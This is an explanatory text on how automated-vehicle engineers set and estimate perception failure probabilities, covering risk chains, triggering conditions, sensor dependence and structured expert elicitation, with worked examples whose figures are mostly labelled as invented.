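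Defenders can also reply to Cox that an ASIL only determines which of five packages of engineering practice applies, so a finer measure of risk would mostly go unused. The standard also requires the highest ASIL that a hazard receives in any situation, so when several situations give D, a dispute over one of them doesn't change the result. This protects against errors in individual situations but not against a mistaken assumption applied to all of them, such as the one made for lane centring, that a Level 2 driver is watching the road.

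## Defining the failure probability that an expert is asked to judge

An ASIL doesn't include how often the system fails, so a company that needs this figure has to obtain it separately. The question "How likely is perception to fail?" has no answer until the analyst specifies the demand, the conditions, the error that counts as a failure, the time window and the software version. Experts who fill these in for themselves may give very different figures even if they agree entirely about the car.

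### What the question has to fix

Werling and colleagues follow one case through most of their account of BMW's Level 3 system. The car is driving itself through a motorway jam when the vehicle ahead steers around another one that has stopped between two lanes. The self-driving car has to detect this stationary vehicle, the intruder, and brake. An analyst might put the question to an expert like this (the release number and the half metre are invented):

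> A car running release 4.2 of the software is travelling at up to 60 km/h on a dry German motorway and encounters a stationary vehicle that intrudes at least one metre into its lane. In a randomly chosen encounter of this kind, what is the probability that the software fails to locate the vehicle's nearest corner to within half a metre while the car can still stop?

"Randomly chosen" means that the expert should average over the encounters that cars really have. An expert who instead pictures a family saloon in full view is judging an easier task. In the BMW example, engineers take the mix of encounters from customers' cars: 72% of the intruders are cars and 28% are lorries, at various angles and positions. They then re-enact the scene 1,000 times on a test track, drawing the details from that mix.

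The conditions that the probability covers can be hard to define. The example system does not operate in rain, but the car must detect the rain before it can hand over to the driver. The analyst must therefore decide whether an encounter in the first minute of a shower should count toward the probability.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that the word "error" has two meanings. In dependability engineering, an error is something that may lead to a system failure, while in learning theory it measures how far a learned function is from the ideal one. It is safer to give the expert a distance in metres than to use the word "error".

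Even then, a pass mark doesn't show how serious a failure is. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, takes half a second to react (an invented value) and brakes at 7 m/s² (the value in the BMW example). It needs about 28 metres to stop. If the system detects the intruder at 27 metres, it fails the test, but the car hits the intruder at only 15 km/h. If it detects the intruder at 20 metres, the collision speed is 39 km/h, and if it never does, the speed is 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues therefore treat detection distance as a continuous quantity and count only complete misses and very large errors as failures. An expert would then give a range for the distance as well as a probability of a complete miss.

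The definition needs to specify two time windows. The first is the time the system has to respond within an encounter. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, keep a separate category for hazards that the system first overlooks and then perceives late, because braking may no longer prevent the accident. The second is the period the estimate covers, since an estimate based on summer traffic may be wrong by winter.

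The version matters because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, data largely determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how conventional software behaves. A network retrained on new images is therefore a new system, even if its code is unchanged. BMW's engineers record raw sensor signals during track tests so they can replay them through each new release, which saves repeating the tests only while the sensors stay the same. Werling and colleagues consider data from an earlier generation of sensors insufficient for predicting how the latest ones will perform.

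### From images to encounters to hours

Developers often measure how well a network detects objects in single images. According to Popov and colleagues, good learned systems detect between 80% and 99% of objects. Suppose the software performs at the top of this range and misses the intruder in 1% of images. The camera records 25 images a second, and the car fails to brake in time only if the software misses the intruder in every image for a full second.

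If misses in successive images were independent, the probability of 25 in a row would be 0.01²⁵, or 10⁻⁵⁰. This figure is implausible because whatever caused the first miss is probably still there a twenty-fifth of a second later. The table shows what happens if a miss makes another miss in the next image more likely. Every row assumes that the camera misses in 1% of images, and the last column assumes one encounter every 50 hours.

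| Chance that the next image is also a miss | Failure probability per encounter | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent images) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 80% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% (all images or none) | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The miss rate per image is therefore almost useless for estimating the failure probability per encounter unless we also know how long misses last. The definition of failure matters just as much. If a single missed image counted as a failure, 22% of encounters would be failures even if misses were independent across images.

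Dependence also makes a test set less informative than an independent one of the same size. If a miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, a million consecutive images give about as precise an estimate of the miss rate as 53,000 independent ones.

A similar problem arises when engineers split recordings into training and test sets. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, warn that the two sets are often highly correlated because cars record data one moment after another in the same places. The measured accuracy on the test set may then be too high.

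False obstacles need a different conversion because they can occur without the car encountering a real obstacle. A camera taking 25 images a second produces 90,000 an hour, so one false obstacle per million images means one about every 11 hours. Engineers usually keep most of these from making the car brake by having the software ignore detections that last only a moment. But waiting to see whether a detection lasts also makes the car slower to react to real obstacles, so an expert can't judge either failure probability without knowing how long the software waits.

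### The risk chain

A failure probability per encounter becomes a risk to people only when combined with other quantities. For short-lived situations such as the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues multiply four of them:

injury rate = scenario rate × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury.

The first factor, the scenario rate, is how often the situation arises per hour. Each probability that follows is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the second factor, the failure probability per demand, is the chance that the car behaves dangerously once it is in the situation. For a continuous task, such as following a lorry, the first factor becomes the share of driving time spent in the situation, and the second becomes the rate of dangerous behaviour per hour during that time.

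In the example, fleet data suggest that a car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. A car that doesn't react hits the intruder with probability 1. According to accident statistics, the probability that such a collision causes a fatal injury is 0.1. If the car never reacted, the chain would give 0.002 fatal crashes an hour, or one every 500 hours.

Werling and colleagues allow this scenario a budget of 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes an hour. The largest acceptable failure probability is therefore

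10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in two million encounters. They caution that they chose their examples to explain the method and sacrificed some realism, particularly in the numbers. None of these figures describes the safety of the BMW on sale.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is the highest failure probability the car is allowed, and nobody has estimated that the car meets it. An expert asked for the failure probability should give their own estimate, which could be a thousand times higher. The limit also depends on how much risk the company decides to accept. In another of the paper's invented examples, human drivers cause 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ an hour, so the risk budget for the partly blocked lane would be a tenth of the human rate. If the company allotted this scenario only a hundredth, the limit would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ without any change in the car.

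The same case gets only ASIL B, from ratings of E2, C3 and S3. Anyone who inferred the required failure probability from that grade would probably set it too high. At 0.02 encounters an hour, the limit allows 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. That rate is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508, and trade publications usually compare SIL 3 with ASIL D. Werling and colleagues explain that the ASIL table is based on a fixed acceptable risk that is never stated, whereas their own budget depends on how safely people drive on the same roads and how many other scenarios share the total. They would like a revised standard to link ASILs to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does for SILs.

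The chain is attractive partly because it allows perception to fail far more often than the car is allowed to crash. Popov and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which most perception failures do no harm because there is no hazard at the time. But the chain is accurate only if its factors are averages over the same encounters and do not rise and fall together. Werling and colleagues give the example of lorries, which can be harder to track because of their length and can also change how badly people are hurt in a collision.

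Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the system fails in 1.5 of every million encounters with lorries and 0.11 of every million with cars, and that a collision is fatal 25% of the time with a lorry and 4% with a car. If 28% of encounters are with lorries, the average failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the average fatality probability is about 0.1, as in the example. Multiplying these averages gives about 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per encounter. Calculating lorries and cars separately gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice as high, so an expert could judge both averages correctly and still contribute to a figure that is too low.

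Werling and colleagues therefore replace the simple chain with a simulation for the scenarios that matter most. In 100,000 simulated encounters with a partly blocked lane, the probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. This was seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The main cause was speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the intruder later and the car took longer to stop. The example's remedy is to cap how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. This cap changes the encounters, so experts would need to reassess any failure probability they had judged beforehand.

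### Triggering conditions

Adee and colleagues describe the aim of ISO 21448 as identifying a system's limitations and the triggering conditions that expose them. For example, a camera's difficulty with poor contrast is a limitation, and low sun is a triggering condition. Engineers have to look for both because a limitation does no harm until a triggering condition occurs.

Splitting a failure probability by triggering condition can make it easier to judge. Suppose that the sun is low in 2% of encounters and that the system then misses one intruder in a thousand, but only one in a million otherwise. The overall failure probability is

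0.02 × 10⁻³ + 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Engineers can look up how often the sun is low, and they can estimate a miss rate of one in a thousand reasonably well on a test track. The expert still has to judge the miss rate of one in a million in the remaining 98% of cases, but here it hardly affects the total. That would change if the list of conditions had left out an important one, because the 98% would then include it.

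The split also means that an expert can confuse the probability of failure under a condition with the probability that the condition was present when the system failed. In this example, the sun was low in 95% of the failures, but the system fails in only 0.1% of encounters with low sun. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, reports posterior probabilities of 58.72% for occlusion (part of the object being hidden) and 45.76% for bad weather as contributors to object detection failures. These figures are the probabilities of each condition once detection has failed, so they do not mean that the system misses more than half of all partly hidden objects.

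Adee and colleagues note that the 2019 edition of the standard lists factors to consider in a scene but gives no concrete method for modelling them. Werling and colleagues start with a list of factors drawn up by sensor specialists and test it by experiment. They use simulated data to show that the results depend on the experiment's design. Varying one factor at a time, in 100 runs, showed no effect of the intruder's angle on the detection distance. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values for four factors, in 96 runs, showed a clear effect at high speed. The first design had varied the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. An expert who had learned about the sensor from tests of the first kind would have wrongly but confidently believed that the angle did not matter in fast encounters.

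ISO/PAS 8800 helps a team develop a learned component to a target, such as a given error rate, but assumes that the team already has that target. Werling and colleagues criticise this gap. They also report that ISO/PAS 8800, unlike ISO 26262, does not vary its recommended methods with the integrity level. If a team knows only that its pedestrian detector is part of an ASIL B function, ISO/PAS 8800 would therefore give it neither a target nor methods specific to ASIL B.

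The risk chain can provide the missing target. In the partly blocked lane, the whole response may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, so perception must fail no more often than that. The engineers can then decide how to divide this requirement among the sensors, but they need a model of how the sensors' failures are related.

### What experts and data each contribute

A Bayesian network is one such model. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, usually from cause to effect, and each variable has a table of probabilities. The table for a missed object might give the probability of a miss for each combination of occlusion and reflection. Experts can supply the arrows, the tables or both.

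In the study by Adee and colleagues, two lidar experts supplied the arrows, and the team filled in the tables from recorded data. The test car had four lidars on its roof and drove mostly on motorways around Stuttgart, producing about 20,000 data records. The experts proposed that occlusion and truncation (part of the object lying outside the sensor's view) affect misses directly, and that weather affects them indirectly, through the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. The team calculated the table entries from counts. For example, the entry for heavily hidden objects is the number that the system missed divided by the number that it encountered.

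Counting failures is a sensible way to estimate the probability of common events, but it works poorly for rare ones. If the system has met ten objects in some combination of conditions and missed none, the failure probability in the table is zero. Adee and colleagues divided the area around the car into rectangles of 20 by 10 metres, each with its own set of tables. For fully visible objects, some rectangles had a failure rate of zero while their neighbours had higher rates, and the experts asked for more data there. Unusual conditions such as tunnel lighting have the same problem. For its sensors, by contrast, the BMW team adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials before dividing, so ten successes out of ten give a failure probability of one in twelve. This is cautious, but supporting a claim of one in a million this way would take about a million trials.

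The arrows in the network can also be wrong. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) used a statistical test to find scenes to which the first network gave a surprisingly low probability. On average, the test selected under 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine one by one. Among the scenes selected for unexpected misses, the experts found a possible new triggering condition in 33 and none in 29.

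They then added some of their suggestions to the network to see whether fewer scenes looked surprising. Adding traffic density reduced the number by about a quarter for misses and by half for occlusion, and the experts accepted it. Adding vehicle activity, such as whether a vehicle was parked or moving, increased the number by 29%, and they rejected it. Distinguishing motorways from city streets reduced the number by only 4%, which the experts called inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and 863 from cities.

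These results are good evidence that experts can propose useful arrows in the network and that data can correct those arrows, but weaker evidence that the network is right, because the experts who suggested the conditions also decided which to keep. Adee and colleagues accept that no number of rounds can show the list of conditions is complete.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, prefer the same division of work. They think experts are better placed to justify claims about causes, but that experts' judgements of probabilities are prone to bias. They also use invented data for a camera that works in sun, rain and snow to show why the direction of the causal arrows matters. The camera misses 5.5% of objects overall but 4.8% in bright scenes, mainly because bright scenes are usually sunny. A designer might decide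 from these rates to brighten every image, but if all scenes were bright whatever the weather, the miss rate would be 5.9%.

An expert could therefore give two correct answers to a question about brightness, depending on whether the analyst means scenes that happen to be bright or scenes that somebody makes bright. The analyst needs the first answer to estimate risk on existing roads and the second to choose a safety measure. In the example, a filter that brightened the images raised the miss rate to 5.66%, while one that moved them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

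### When sensors fail together

The partly blocked lane has the same two-out-of-three rule for braking as the pedestrian example, with a camera, a radar and a lidar. If the sensors miss with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two miss is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The first three terms are the probabilities that both sensors in each pair miss. Together they count a miss by all three sensors three times, so the last term subtracts two of those counts. With the earlier estimates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, the formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

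A hypothetical shared cause that disables all three sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters raises this failure probability about tenfold, as the heavy spray did earlier, but barely changes each sensor's own miss rate. The table shows the failure probability for different shared causes and how much the engineers would gain by halving every sensor's separate misses.

| Probability of the shared cause | Sensors as estimated | Separate misses halved |
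|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the sensors share no cause of failure, halving each sensor's miss probability cuts the system's failure probability to a quarter, but a shared cause with probability 10⁻⁴ limits the reduction to about 7%. In that case, the judgement about dependence matters much more than what the experts or the tests have established about each sensor alone.

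A shared cause of this size is plausible. The best of the three sensors misses about one intruder in a thousand, and only one in ten of those misses would need a cause that also made the other two miss the intruder. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. The intruder in a partly blocked lane is stationary, so two of the three sensors share a known weakness in this scenario.

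But a shared cause does not always have a large effect. In another invented example from Gansch and colleagues, heavy traffic affects both of a car's sensors, and the combined system is nearly ten times as likely to miss an object in heavy traffic as in light traffic. Yet their tables imply that both sensors miss in 1.93 out of 10,000 cases, compared with 1.83 if their misses were independent. The difference is only 6% because traffic strongly affects the second sensor but changes the first sensor's miss rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

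The effect is large when the same condition makes both sensors much worse. Suppose that two sensors each miss 5% of intruders in heavy spray and 0.05% otherwise, and that 1% of encounters happen in spray. Each sensor misses about one intruder in a thousand overall, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same intruder in about one encounter in a million. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the intruder in about 25 encounters in a million, nearly all of them in spray.

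An analyst should therefore ask experts, "Of the encounters in which the lidar misses a stationary vehicle, in what share does the radar miss it too?" This would be more useful than simply asking whether the sensors are independent. If they were, the answer would be the radar's ordinary miss rate, perhaps 0.2%. An expert who answers 10% has rejected independence, even if they would have accepted it when asked in general terms. The analyst can then ask which conditions cause the shared misses and include those conditions in the network.

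Engineers can also reduce the dependence. In the BMW example, they use sensors that work on different physical principles and train each sensor's network on separately collected data. When they can name a shared cause, they split the test data by that cause and estimate the failure probabilities within each part. They also keep a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors, because it may have a large effect on the combined system. Werling and colleagues think such measures can support an assumption of independence. But they say that the sensors' performance limitations usually still have some influences in common, and that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strong the dependence is.

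For the required failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, assuming that the sensors fail independently would shorten the test from about two million encounters without a failure to about 2,450 without a miss by any sensor. But a shared cause that disabled the sensors in one encounter in a million would by itself cause failures at twice the permitted rate.

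## How a structured elicitation is run

In a structured elicitation, a company puts the same precise, written question to several experts instead of relying on its most senior perception engineer. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range, and an analyst combines their answers using a documented procedure.

The best-known precedent in a safety analysis is NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear power plants. Few data existed on questions such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand after the reactor core melted. Reviewers had criticised the use of expert opinion in an earlier draft, so the study team convened panels of specialists for the final version. The specialists practised judging probabilities, heard each question explained, did their own calculations and presented them to one another. Each then gave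 a probability distribution in a separate interview, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights. Panel members could therefore learn from each other without having to agree, and their disagreements widened the final ranges.

Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, point out that engineers helped develop such procedures but have published few recent examples of using them. They describe one from the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to estimate how many aircraft of a new type, codenamed Skua, it would lose over the fleet's life. Australian forces had never flown the type, so experts had to adjust loss records from elsewhere for differences in weather, crew experience and other factors.

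### From the panel to the written record

The Skua team invited 113 people, from new graduates to principal engineers, of whom 23 agreed and 20 finished. The team wanted a varied panel because it is hard to predict who will judge uncertainty well. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well on the team's test questions, although the sample was small. A panel on pedestrian detection would need people who know the sensors, the training data and the customer fleet. It should also include someone from outside the team that built the detector, because people with a stake in an outcome may overestimate the chance of a good one (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*).

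The analyst then compiles an evidence file with the test results, fleet data and known triggering conditions, and gives everyone the same copy. Next, the experts receive training, because few engineers are used to expressing what they know as a probability distribution. They learn what a 5% quantile is (a value they think the true answer has only a 5% chance of falling below) and practise on a question that doesn't matter.

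The wording of the questions needs a trial run with someone outside the panel. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes a panel that judged whether a network fault near a coast would lead to the loss of an underwater vehicle. Some experts assumed the vehicle would drift onto a beach, where a crew could recover it, and others assumed it would hit rocks.

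Suppose that five perception engineers receive this question (the question and their answers are invented):

> At dusk, cars running release 4.2 will meet pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle, with about half the body hidden when they first come into view. Out of 100,000 such encounters, chosen at random from those the cars will have, in how many will the software fail to report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop?

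In the Skua team's format, each expert gives the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then a best estimate, and then their confidence that the range contains the truth. The analyst stretches or shrinks every range to 90% confidence so that the answers are comparable. If an engineer gives a range of 40 to 90, a best estimate of 60, and 60% confidence, the adjusted range is 30 to 105, because both distances from the best estimate grow by half. With small counts, this adjustment can push the lower limit below zero, so the expert should check the result.

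Experts also write down their reasons. In the Skua workshops, a second facilitator took notes on the discussion, which revealed that the experts had read one question in two equally valid ways, so the team split the question in two. Without such notes, nobody can later tell whether a high estimate came from evidence or from a misunderstanding.

Many organisations don't document how they elicited expert judgements. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service in England. Companies used expert judgement in 23 of them, for 173 quantities in total, but only four submissions included specific details of the method, such as a questionnaire or transcript.

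### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

Analysts usually collect private estimates before any discussion, and ask for the two ends of the range before the best estimate. They do this to limit anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a number that is already in mind. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. On a panel, the first figure anyone mentions can have the same effect.

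Availability is the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named causes and a branch for everything else. Participants attributed about 8% of failures to "everything else". Another group saw the diagram without three of the named causes and attributed 14% to "everything else", although the first group had attributed 47% to those three causes and "everything else" combined. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A perception panel could likewise underweight a triggering condition that the evidence file leaves out. One precaution is to have each expert list possible causes of failure before opening the file.

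The Skua exercise tested experts for overconfidence using seed questions, whose answers the analysts knew and the experts were not supposed to know. Eleven experts already knew or had looked up at least one answer, some because they had misread the instructions, so the analysts scored only the other nine. The typical expert's 90% ranges contained five of the 14 true answers (36%), whereas a well-calibrated expert's would contain about 13. The experts were overconfident even though they had stated their own confidence, which earlier research had found reduces overconfidence compared with giving a fixed 90% range.

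### From three numbers to a curve

The five engineers give these privately judged numbers of missed pedestrians per 100,000 encounters:

| Engineer | 5% quantile | 50% quantile (median) | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network developer | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Lidar engineer | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Camera engineer | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Test engineer | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| Fleet-data engineer | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |

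Three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. They do not show how the probability is spread within each interval or where the outer two end. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains that analysts using this model usually spread the probability evenly within each interval. To set the outer limits, they take the range from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave and extend it by 10% of its width on each side.

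Because the experts share a scale, one expert's high estimate can raise another's mean. The fleet-data engineer's high estimate extends the scale to about 3,500, so the network developer's top 5% of probability covers 80 to 3,500. The developer's mean becomes 118, which is above the developer's own 95% quantile of 80. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that vary by factors of ten, still gives a mean of 94.

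The alternative is to fit a standard curve. The analyst chooses the curve whose quantiles come closest to the expert's, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. A lognormal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, fits these five engineers exactly because each one's outer quantiles are the median divided and multiplied by the same factor. The developer's factor is 4, so the spread of the curve is σ = ln(4)/1.645 = 0.84, and its mean is

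20 × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 29.

The developer's three answers are therefore compatible with a mean of 29 or 118. The mean matters because the risk chain uses it as the probability of a miss at the next encounter. Analysts should show experts the fitted curve and its consequences and let them change their numbers.

### Averaging the experts

Suppose one expert puts a failure probability at 10⁻³ and another at 10⁻⁷. The arithmetic average is half their sum, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The geometric average is the square root of their product, or 10⁻⁵, which is fifty times lower. If the second expert said 10⁻⁹ instead, the arithmetic average would hardly change, because the higher figure almost entirely determines it, but the geometric average would fall to 10⁻⁶.

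The arithmetic average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. The failure probability then has an even chance of being 10⁻³, so the overall probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The geometric average is more natural if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same order of magnitude. For a safety decision, the first assumption is usually easier to defend, because the expert who says 10⁻³ may know of a weakness that the other has overlooked.

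Analysts can average whole curves in the same two ways. If expert i's curve is fᵢ(θ) and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the arithmetic version, called the linear pool, is

f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ).

The geometric version, called the logarithmic pool, is

f(θ) = k × f₁(θ)^w₁ × f₂(θ)^w₂ × … × fₙ(θ)^wₙ,

where k makes the total probability 1. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explain why they chose the linear pool. In a logarithmic pool, a value that any single expert considers impossible gets zero probability, whatever the others think. If two experts' curves barely overlap, most of the probability can also end up in the gap between them, where neither expert expected the answer to be.

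With equal weights and lognormal curves, the five engineers' private answers combine as follows:

| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10 | 75 | 1,410 | 298 |
| Logarithmic pool | 26 | 91 | 315 | 121 |

The two pools have similar medians, but the linear pool's mean is more than twice the logarithmic pool's, and about three quarters of the linear pool's mean comes from the fleet-data engineer's estimate. The engineer puts the chance of more than 315 misses at 87%, while the chance is only 5% under the logarithmic pool.

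Averaging the quantiles in each column is a shortcut that hides part of the engineers' disagreement. It gives 57, 214 and 814, a much narrower range than the linear pool's, and the median is higher than four of the five engineers' own medians. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging quantiles increases prediction error, especially with equal weights.

### Four procedures

The main procedures differ in how far experts may influence each other and in who produces the final distribution.

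| Procedure | Contact between experts | Final distribution | Assumption about discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They see anonymous summaries of the answers and revise over several rounds | What they converge on, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | Experts learn from others' answers, but open debate gives too much influence to status and confidence |
| SHELF | They judge privately, then discuss with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on | A well-run discussion combines knowledge better than a formula |
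| IDEA | They judge privately, discuss, then revise privately | An average, usually with equal weights | Discussion improves individual judgements, but pressure to agree distorts them |
| Classical Model | None required while they judge | An average weighted by performance on seed questions | Past accuracy is a better guide than agreement |

Delphi dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and has many variants. Soares and colleagues report that researchers have defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority avoids having to define consensus by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final distributions. If the organisers circulated only numbers, the five engineers might all drift towards 100 without learning why the fleet-data engineer had said 800.

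SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, starts with private judgements, often a minimum, a maximum, a median and the two quartiles. The facilitator shows the group the curves fitted to these judgements and explores the differences. The group then agrees on a distribution for what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so experts who still disagree can keep their own opinions. Because the result depends on the discussion, it can't be calculated from the experts' private answers. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the range too narrow, and that using the impartial observer to prevent this requires an experienced facilitator.

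IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the example, the discussion reveals that the fleet-data engineer was thinking of pedestrians who are almost completely hidden, because the fleet recordings contain many of them. The question was about pedestrians with half the body hidden, so the engineer halves all three estimates, to 100, 400 and 1,600. The network developer hears about a track test in which the software performed poorly with dark clothing at dusk, and doubles their own estimates to 10, 40 and 160. The other experts change nothing. The linear pool now has quantiles of 15, 82 and 725 and a mean of 189. The median has hardly changed, but the mean has fallen by more than a third, mostly because the engineer corrected a misreading of the question.

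In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, experts give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both the seed questions and the target questions. The analyst scores each expert's seed answers for calibration and for how narrow the ranges are, multiplies the two scores to get a weight, and can exclude experts whose calibration is too poor (the next section gives the formulas). Suppose only two engineers keep weight, with 0.6 for the test engineer and 0.4 for the camera engineer. Their original answers then combine to 27, 105 and 381, with a mean of 143. Excluding the fleet-data engineer's estimate improves the result if that estimate came only from misreading the question, but loses information if it also reflected something real in the fleet recordings.

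### Which procedure works best

Soares and colleagues found "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between the procedures. Williams and colleagues directly compared two of them, the Classical Model and SHELF. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions privately, then later discussed the same questions and agreed on answers under SHELF. The Classical Model's medians were closest to the truth, with an average squared error of 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on two other scores, which reward a distribution for placing high probability near the true answer.

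SHELF had an advantage in the comparison, because the experts gave its answers after they had already considered each question once and seen each other's first answers. With three people and ten questions, the differences could also easily be due to chance.

In the study, one specialist performed so badly that they received no weight under the Classical Model. Their answers differed most from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, they would have received the largest weight, 0.45. The pedestrian question also asks for a number out of 100,000, so the engineers should practise with that scale before anyone scores them.

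The Skua results support both averaging and discussion. Equal-weight averages of the private estimates gave 90% ranges that contained 13 of the 14 true answers, although these ranges were about twice as wide as a typical individual's. After the discussion, eight of the nine experts were better calibrated, and their ranges typically contained two or three more true answers, but six of the nine still failed the usual statistical test of calibration. Weighting experts by performance narrowed the averaged ranges without reducing the number of true answers they contained, but Hemming and colleagues measured this on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which biases the result in the method's favor.

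Cooke and colleagues measured how much different methods improve on a simple average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29%. Using performance weights instead of equal weights raised this to 58%. This is evidence for performance weighting, though it comes from the method's inventor.

For the pedestrian question, it seems safest to have the engineers estimate privately, discuss, and then revise privately. The discussion can uncover a misreading, and revising privately lets a lone dissenter keep a high estimate. Seed questions could then show whether the engineers' ranges are too narrow.

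### Elicitations for automated vehicles and ships

Brito and Chang describe an elicitation for Nereid-UI, an underwater vehicle for exploring beneath polar ice. In June 2012, before the vehicle had any operating record, five experts from the United States, France and the United Kingdom met at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. They gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for the probability of each of 113 possible failures during a 20-hour mission.

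The experts' answers differed so much that the analysts divided the experts into optimists and pessimists for each failure. For the thruster, the optimists' median estimates averaged 0.23% and the pessimists' averaged 26.5%. The analysts used a fault tree, which calculates the probability of a system failure from those of its parts. The chance of losing the vehicle in a 20-hour mission under ice was 55% using the optimists' figures and 91% using the pessimists'. The analysts had averaged the lower bounds, medians and upper bounds separately, the shortcut Cooke and colleagues advise against.

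Nereid-UI then completed 15 of its first 16 missions, and a software configuration error ended the other. Brito and Chang nevertheless concluded that the pessimists had been more reliable. Their statistical test seems to contain a mistake, because it compares the predictions with six successes instead of 15. They obtained the six by multiplying 16 by 0.38, the probability of exactly 15 successes if each mission has a 15 in 16 chance of succeeding.

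The missions lasted about 55 hours in total. The optimists' failure rate predicts about two failures in that time and the pessimists' predicts between six and seven, so the record fits the optimists' rate better. The record is still weak evidence about travel under ice, because several missions were short tests of launching and recovering the vehicle.

Other studies use experts for more limited tasks. *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation* starts from accidents in which manually controlled ships ran aground off China. Sessions with experts extended the analysis to other modes of operation, and the experts gave ratings as intervals, which were used to rank the modes by risk. The lidar experts who worked with Adee and colleagues gave no probabilities.

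*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) quotes UK government guidance that calls structured elicitation "costly in time and resource". The Skua experts had two and a half weeks to answer 32 questions privately and then attended a two-day workshop. An analyst can save effort by first checking which estimates would change the result.

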